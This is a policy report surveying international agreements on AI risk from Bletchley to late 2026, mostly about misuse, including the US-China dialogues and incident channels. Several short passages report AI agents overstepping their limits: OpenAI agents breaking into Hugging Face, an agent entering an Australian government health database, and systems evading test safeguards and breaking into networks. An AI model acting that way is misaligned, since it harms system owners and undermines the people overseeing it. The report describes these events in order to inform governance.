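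Real governments don't know p, and they can't be sure when better evidence will arrive. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests ways to get evidence sooner, including tests in realistic settings, monitoring after release and incident reporting. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights another approach called "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. This lets people argue about the response before they know whom it will burden.

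Annual reports are too slow for some of these decisions. The 2026 Safety Report came out two months before an AI model first completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small company. The UN panel's report came out five months before the institute announced that models had broken into its much harder network. The panel can publish shorter briefs between annual reports, but Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny.

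### Have agreed findings changed any government's position?

Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, before any of these reports existed, and the Safety Report began as a result of the summit where they signed it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that technical consensus is necessary for any global commitment on AI harms. Agreed findings may still make a commitment more precise.

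It is hard to name a government that has changed its position because of any of the three. The clearest change came from the United States, which took part at Bletchley but later opposed the UN panel and gave political reasons for doing so. The panel may not prescribe policy, so any pressure to act has to come from others. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

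The findings may matter more to countries without their own experts. The UN panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models. A statement that specialists find obvious could still help an official there question a company's claims. The panel's next annual report, due before a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, will have more time for outside review.

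National testing seems to prompt a faster response than international panels do. Britain's cyber agency, for example, reacted to the AI Security Institute's December results without waiting for an international panel to agree.

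## What have summits and the United Nations agreed about AI misuse?

Since 2023, governments have discussed AI misuse at four AI summits and in several United Nations bodies, and almost everything they have agreed to is voluntary. The first two summits named weapons and cyberattacks. The next two attracted more countries and covered more subjects, but their texts contain much less about deliberate harm. In late 2026, a smaller group of governments and companies began writing about misuse in detail again.

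### Bletchley and Seoul: misuse by name

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration about "frontier" AI, the most capable models. They accepted in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse" or from losing control of AI. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation.

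The declaration obliges governments to do very little. They resolved to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. This wording means a government could justify doing nothing by saying that action was not appropriate.

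Fewer countries took part in the practical work. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from a session on the summit's second day, lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions that discussed testing models together. China had agreed that misuse was dangerous, but it was not in this group planning how to test for it.

In May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). A larger group of 27 countries and the EU agreed on the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had supported the Bletchley text but are not among the 27, while Mexico and New Zealand are new.

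The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. A common threshold would have been an advance because governments could have compared test results with it. But the statement only committed them to developing proposals, and the text from the next summit, in Paris, contained no threshold.

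The Seoul leaders also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led to a network of government testing institutes, which began work later in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

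Companies made this promise, the strongest in any of the summit texts, and governments did not take responsibility for enforcing it. In the version of the Seoul Declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada, leaders "note" the commitments, which is one of the weakest verbs diplomats use for something they don't oppose. Each company also writes its own thresholds, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

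The commitments gave developers that had no safety framework a deadline for writing one. A Chinese company also signed them, at a summit where the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' text. But a company's signature does not bind its government or restrict how the state's hackers or weapons scientists use AI.

### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, less about misuse

France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a broader agenda. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. It deals with access to the technology, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praise the earlier summits and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They do not mention cyberattacks or weapons.

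Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) counted 58 countries that signed, including China. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the total at 61, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had led much of the earlier work on frontier risks, refused to sign.

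Britain and the United States had nearly opposite reasons for not signing the statement. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest account of the American position when he told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. A longer passage on misuse might have won over Britain, but probably not the United States, unless France had also removed much of the rest of the statement.

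*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the summit for turning to "boosterism" and found that it had exposed deep fractures in AI governance. That judgement is fair on security. But many governments at the summit had no frontier developers to regulate, and for them access to AI was more urgent than the abilities of models built elsewhere.

The AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, went further in the same direction. Its declaration has sections on access, growth, science, skills, energy and "secure and trusted AI", but does not contain the words "misuse", "risk" or "safety". The security section recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and describes a platform for sharing tools and benchmarks. Signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives such as this platform, and the word "voluntary" appears ten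 times.

The declaration lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States and Britain returned, joining China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine on the list. Very few texts on any security subject could attract all of these governments, and this one did because it contains no obligations on misuse.

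### Who was missing?

The summits began with a small group. In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, took part in none.

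This gap matters for misuse because a country outside the agreements may host the call centre or the lightly guarded AI service that attackers use. Its citizens are also victims, and nobody at the negotiations has a reason to describe the frauds they face.

The New Delhi declaration formally narrowed the gap in participation. Of the UN's 193 members, 75 belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives, so at least 12 of the 87 countries on the New Delhi list, and probably more, came from the other 118. But endorsing a declaration requires much less of a country than helping to write it, and most of these countries still can't test a frontier model themselves.

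### General Assembly resolutions and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote. The United States drafted the text, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. In this one, which covers only non-military AI, governments recognise that "improper or malicious" design and use of AI could hold back development and threaten human rights. They call for safeguards but list no forbidden uses. Two months later, leaders at the Seoul summit said the resolution had "solidified the global understanding" that AI systems need safeguards, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

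In July 2024, China led a second resolution, also adopted without a vote, on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. At the time, the United States could get every other government to accept safeguards in general terms, and China could get them to accept more help for poorer countries.

The Assembly's resolution of August 2025 created the UN scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva over two days in July 2026. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador described it as the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. The other co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, warned that AI in the wrong hands could be used to coerce people, spread propaganda and undermine democratic institutions. Tammsaar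 also pointed out that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear they will never catch up.

The Dialogue was a forum for discussion with no mandate to write binding rules, and its main achievement was attendance. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), carried by allAfrica, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never been part of any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, since 87 countries had endorsed the New Delhi text five months earlier and 111 plus 87 is more than the UN's membership, though some governments may have endorsed that text without joining the discussion. The figure still fits the advisory body's finding that most countries had been left out.

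### What did the Security Council hear?

The Security Council is the UN body that can impose binding duties on all members, but the United States, China and the three other permanent members can each veto its decisions. On 23 September 2026, it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get.

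Much of the alarm that week was about AI systems acting on their own. The UN panel had just published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Neither event was misuse if nobody intended the harm, but both made it easier to imagine what a criminal could do with the same tools.

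Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports proposals from four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, and the heads of three AI companies.

| Speaker | Main proposals | What governments would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements promoting AI that is safe by design | Agree on definitions and technical methods |
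| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, secure channels for sharing threats | Trust one another with sensitive information |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, systems to verify promises, and common tests | Accept checks on themselves and their companies |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents did, and wider use of open-source tools | Require companies to disclose more |

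All four wanted better information about incidents, so this looks like the easiest place to start. Bengio and Amodei both named catastrophic misuse as a danger, and Amodei also proposed that every country agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Countries should find this ban easy to support, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop these weapons by any method. For the same reason, the ban would add little without Amodei's second proposal, a way to check compliance.

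Delangue thought the greatest danger was the gap between those who have powerful AI and those who don't, including the gap between attackers and defenders. Publishing full records of an attack could help defenders everywhere, but it could also show the next attacker what worked. The speakers also had their own interests. Altman and Amodei would probably prefer common standards to dozens of national ones, and Delangue's company hosts open models. Governments should judge the proposals on their merits, but they shouldn't mistake agreement among AI executives for neutral advice.

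The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The meeting was a briefing, so nobody had to vote on the proposals.

### Guterres's framework and Trump's refusal

The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's debate that month, up from five statements four years earlier. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) describes the two most important positions. Guterres asked governments to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight. In what amounted to a reply, President Donald Trump said his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He added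 that his government would encourage the technology, watch it closely and try to keep its lead safely.

Guterres made his case again at the Security Council the next day. He warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). In November he said the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford these measures.

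Some items on that list would not amount to global control. The United States could publish its test results in a common format without giving up any authority. Independent oversight is different, because the models to be overseen are mostly American and Chinese. An evaluator that the US government had not chosen would need access to systems that the government treats as a source of national power. The American objection is therefore strongest against independent oversight, which is the part of the framework that would make the rest believable to other countries. Without it, a small state would have to take the word of the companies and the governments that host them.

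### Two coalition texts

Some governments have acted without waiting for every country to agree. In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement on AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Africa, but the United States and China did not.

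They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The statement's examples are AI systems that evaded test safeguards and broke into real computers, so it is mainly about keeping AI under control. It does not mention misuse by name, although testing and verification would also help against misuse.

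The text that deals most directly with misuse is the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026 (Élysée, 2026), which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

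The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to "dangerous misuse", including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to share information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models, even during training.

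*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the Paris Call is too weak. The wording supports this, since developers agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The call sets no penalty for signatories that break their commitments.

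The promises about open-weight models are even weaker. The shutdown promise covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes every downloaded copy. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, but do not promise to test for it before release. Several signatories publish open models, so a firmer promise might have had fewer signatories.

By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That requirement would provide the missing penalty, much as trade sanctions did for the Montreal Protocol. It would work best if large markets such as the EU adopted it together, but it would also give the United States another reason to see the coalition as a threat to its companies.

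### What did the Bridgetown summit adopt?

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Its Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the close, Guterres issued what he described as a call from Bridgetown, urging governments to begin discussing the risk management framework and to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

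Participants urged several stronger measures, which Xinhua reports as proposals, not decisions. They wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and stronger institutions for responding to AI risks. They also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country would have some computing power.

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made two more specific demands, allAfrica reports. She said a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She argued that this should be a condition of the sale.

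Compensation would help when harm crosses a border, because the victim's government could act against a company it can identify instead of a criminal it can't find. It would also give the company a reason to prevent the harm. But Barbados is a small customer, and a company that disliked its terms could leave. Larger markets, or many small ones together, would have more bargaining power. The kill switch would do little against misuse, since a criminal abroad could keep using the model to attack Barbadian banks after Barbados cut off its own access.

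Finland's communications ministry summed up the meeting's main message in terms almost any government could accept. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric*, the ministry described it as human-centred, well-governed AI whose benefits are shared more evenly.

### The one binding treaty

Unlike the voluntary statements, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is legally binding on those that ratify it. Its early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it by the Paris summit in February 2025.

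A state that joins the treaty must make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, taking account of the severity and probability of their effects. This brings the usual formula for ranking risks into treaty law, but each state sets its own bands and limits. States must also give people who suffer serious violations a way to seek a remedy, and they will report to one another at a regular conference.

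The convention's exclusions cover much of the misuse that people fear most. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to deal with the risks from those companies in other ways.

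If a bank customer loses money to a cloned voice, the AI convention does not make the fraud a crime or help police find the caller. The Budapest Convention, an older treaty on cybercrime, is meant to do both. The AI convention could help a citizen whose government used AI to track peaceful protesters, unless the government successfully presented the tracking as a matter of national security. The only binding AI treaty is therefore less useful against adversarial misuse than the older cybercrime treaty.

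### Did wider participation weaken the wording?

| Text or meeting | Participants | Words on misuse | Legal force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with China | "Intentional misuse"; cybersecurity and biotechnology | Political | Further summits; shared research |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | "Malicious" design and use | Recommendation | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created in 2025 |
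| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Biological and chemical weapons | Political | Proposals for thresholds |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Severe risks, at thresholds companies set | Voluntary | Published safety frameworks |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify | Risks to rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding once in force | Conference of the parties |
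| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Information integrity only | Political | New Delhi summit |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries at first, with the US, China and Russia | None | Voluntary | Platforms for sharing tools |
| Geneva Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all UN members | Raised by a co-chair beforehand | None | Next Dialogue in New York, 2027 |
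| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | Council members and invited experts | Catastrophic misuse; biological weapons | None, as a briefing | Proposals only |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Not named | Political | Explore a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies at first | "Dangerous misuse"; cyber and weapons | Political | Common evaluations; incident alerts |
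| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Issued by the summit | Emphasis on AI capacity | Appeal | Framework sought within a year |

In the summit texts, more signatories seem to lead to weaker language. The reason may be that each additional government is another that could object. If each government independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a passage on misuse, the passage would have a 57% chance of surviving with Bletchley's 28 countries, 17% with New Delhi's 87, and 2% with all 193 UN members.

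The General Assembly nevertheless adopted its warning about malicious use without a vote. Governments judge a passage by what it would require of them, and this one required nothing. China's support for the Bletchley Declaration shows that rival countries can also agree to name misuse as a risk, as long as no one has to act on it. Agreement is harder to reach on texts that include tests, thresholds or outside evaluators, which have had fewer signatories and have lacked at least one of the two leading AI powers.

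The agenda probably shaped the declarations more than the number of countries did. Britain invited governments to discuss frontier risks, while India invited them to discuss development, and each got a declaration on the subject it had chosen. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, and the new one took a different view of AI safety. These changes all happened in a little over two years, so the texts alone can't show how much of the difference came from having more countries take part.

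## What have the United States and China agreed, and what holds them back?

The United States and China produce most of the world's leading AI models, so an agreement between them could cover most of the systems an attacker might want. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not agreed on any limits for the models.

### From Geneva to Beijing

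American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides called the talks "constructive", but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that they produced no joint statement or cooperation project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says this was because the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the Americans to lift export controls.

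That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The promise was probably easy to make because neither government wanted AI to make that decision.

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting hold of AI models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. He described its purpose more broadly than Bessent had, saying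 the countries should together promote "the development and governance of AI" (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). The newsletter aisafetychina wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

### What did the September summit set up?

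Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' regular trade consultations. Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published separate statements on 26 September.

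| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Term for the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both leaders chose | "Artificial intelligence" |

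*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American timetable, and *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese terms. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, but an official who took the American term literally might conclude that the talks did not cover a cheap voice-cloning tool.

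The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Apart from setting up the talks and the channel, neither statement on the AI dialogue included a commitment that one government could accuse the other of breaking.

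Trump also sent mixed signals about how much he wanted to cooperate. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called at the White House for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. A week later, Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

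### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said the American side expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had mentioned neither subject. A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue.

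Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions a separate AI session, so it is unclear whether the promised round took place. The leaders' meeting may have replaced it.

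Bessent did announce another result, a pledge by Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human, which would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small skirmish. Xinhua reported only Xi's general appeal for human control, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge would restrain only the two countries' militaries, not criminals or terrorists.

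### What the incident channel lacks

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements about the warning channel did not name its staff, define a reportable incident or explain what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

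The threshold matters most, because it determines what an alert means. Suppose each country records 1,000 AI incidents a year, five of which threaten the other country. With a low threshold, officials might report four of those five along with 100 harmless incidents. Only about 4% of alerts would matter, and the recipients might start to ignore them. With a high threshold, officials might report two dangerous incidents and four harmless ones. A third of the alerts would matter, but the other country would never hear about three real threats. Either threshold could be reasonable, but if a government doesn't know which one its rival uses, it can't tell whether a lack of alerts means nothing has happened.

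Bessent describes the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Such reporting suits an accident at a laboratory better than misuse. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might learn about the attack only from the Americans. The channel would be more useful against misuse if either side could also ask for help with an attack that involved the other's models.

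In November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants met in Dubai for unofficial talks on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". A shared scale could become the basis for an alert threshold, but the governments would still have to choose the tier at which they must call each other.

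### Misuse by non-state actors as common ground

CISS has run these unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Two American and two Chinese participants have written essays on whether their countries could work together against AI misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that despite their rivalry, both countries want to protect their infrastructure and public safety from such misuse. Zheng Lefeng adds that this cooperation would not require either country to limit its AI development.

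| Author | Main proposals | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Chan (US) | Common safety guidelines, shared information on attackers, emergency hotlines | Each country would need new institutions at home |
| Michael O'Hanlon (US) | Chan's measures, plus screening of people who want advanced DNA synthesis tools | They may not be enough while the major powers use technology against each other |
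| Qi Haotian (China) | Similar safeguards adopted in parallel, limited technical exchanges, joint scenario exercises | Safeguards must not hold back development or widen technology gaps |
| Zheng Lefeng (China) | Official talks on non-state actors, shared "red lines", then wider rules through the UN | Two countries alone cannot contain a technology that spreads so easily |

A terrorist group might attack an American bank and make the attack look Chinese, a danger that neither country can handle alone. Over Chan's hotline, Chinese officials could immediately deny involvement and share evidence about the real source before the Americans retaliated. They would still have to persuade the Americans that the denial was true, so Chan also wants regular exchanges in calm periods.

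Chan also suggests sharing examples of attackers' prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible identities. The two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on cybercrime and terrorism before. In Shenzhen, Xi said that joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had already produced good results, though he gave no figures. Fraud may be the most practical place to start, because police in both countries already work on it and sharing a list of scammers reveals little about either country's best models.

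The American and Chinese authors differ most over restrictions and institutions. Chan wants one set of guidelines, so that attackers can't switch to whichever country's models are less strict. Qi would have each government start by adopting similar practices separately, which requires less trust but could leave gaps. Both Chinese authors warn against cutting countries off from technology. Qi wants cooperation to help developing countries build their own capacity, and Zheng opposes "comprehensive technology denial regimes". The two American essays do not discuss export controls.

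O'Hanlon doubts that misuse can be separated from the wider rivalry, and ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence both could accept. Cooperation on AI might never start if it had to wait for that. Qi's step-by-step approach is more realistic, and the Lima agreement shows that the two governments can settle a narrow question while larger disputes continue.

But the common ground is smaller than the essays suggest. After Shenzhen, Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and called America's technological lead the best defence. A Chinese official could agree that criminals should not have such tools and still refuse to restrict the open-weight models that help Chinese companies win users abroad. Chan's common guidelines would also do little about copies people had already downloaded. Hotlines and shared information avoid both problems,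 so they are better first steps.

### The race for advantage

Both governments want to avoid a disaster, but they also think leading in AI will bring economic and military power. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the network that this makes it very difficult for the countries to take aggressive action together. American companies face the same pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

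Export controls are the most visible part of this contest. The United States has eased some controls on AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to more advanced chips. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the limits as a test of the improved relationship.

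The talks have no natural place for these disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* points out that the Board of Trade, which the leaders created in May, appears to deal only with "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out chips and AI. Yet the first AI dialogue took place within trade consultations, where Chinese negotiators could easily offer safety commitments in return for chips. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any such deal. That is sensible, because the Americans could not take the chips back if China later broke its promises, and they would have trouble finding out whether it had. But if they refuse, American negotiators need something else to offer.

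The countries also distrust each other's software. In late October or early November, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, contrasts this order with Microsoft's decision to offer a DeepSeek model to its customers.

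Another dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers object when Chinese rivals distill American models, because it lets them copy expensive research at a fraction of the cost. Distillation also matters for misuse, since the copy can acquire many of the original's skills without its safeguards. The dispute makes joint testing harder, because a tester who sends a model many difficult questions and keeps the answers is collecting the same material a competitor would want. But it is no reason to avoid sharing a few dozen examples of criminals' prompts, which would be of little use for training.

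### Fear of revealing too much

Even a technical exchange can reveal what a country can do. If American officials explained how they had found that a model could break into a well-defended network, China would also learn that the United States had such a model and which defences it could beat. Chan told EconoTimes that the countries might begin by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

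Some American supporters of the dialogue value it for what it reveals about China. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says that talks help Washington see where China is going with AI, where it is vulnerable and how to "exploit" that vulnerability. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to send diplomats who know little about the models.

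### Who should make the rules?

Chinese officials and scholars generally want the UN to have a large role. Zheng proposes adding misuse by non-state actors to the work of the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, and eventually building a non-proliferation system for AI. In July 2025, China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. That month, the Trump administration published a plan to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

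Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the gap between the United States and China as growing in the summer of 2026. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

This disagreement need not stop the incident channel, because the channel requires no international body. The disagreement is a much larger obstacle to Zheng's plan to turn bilateral red lines into global rules, and it also leaves other countries without the same warnings. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government system in June 2026 harmed neither the United States nor China, so a channel between the two would not have helped Australia.

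### Are the talks worth having?

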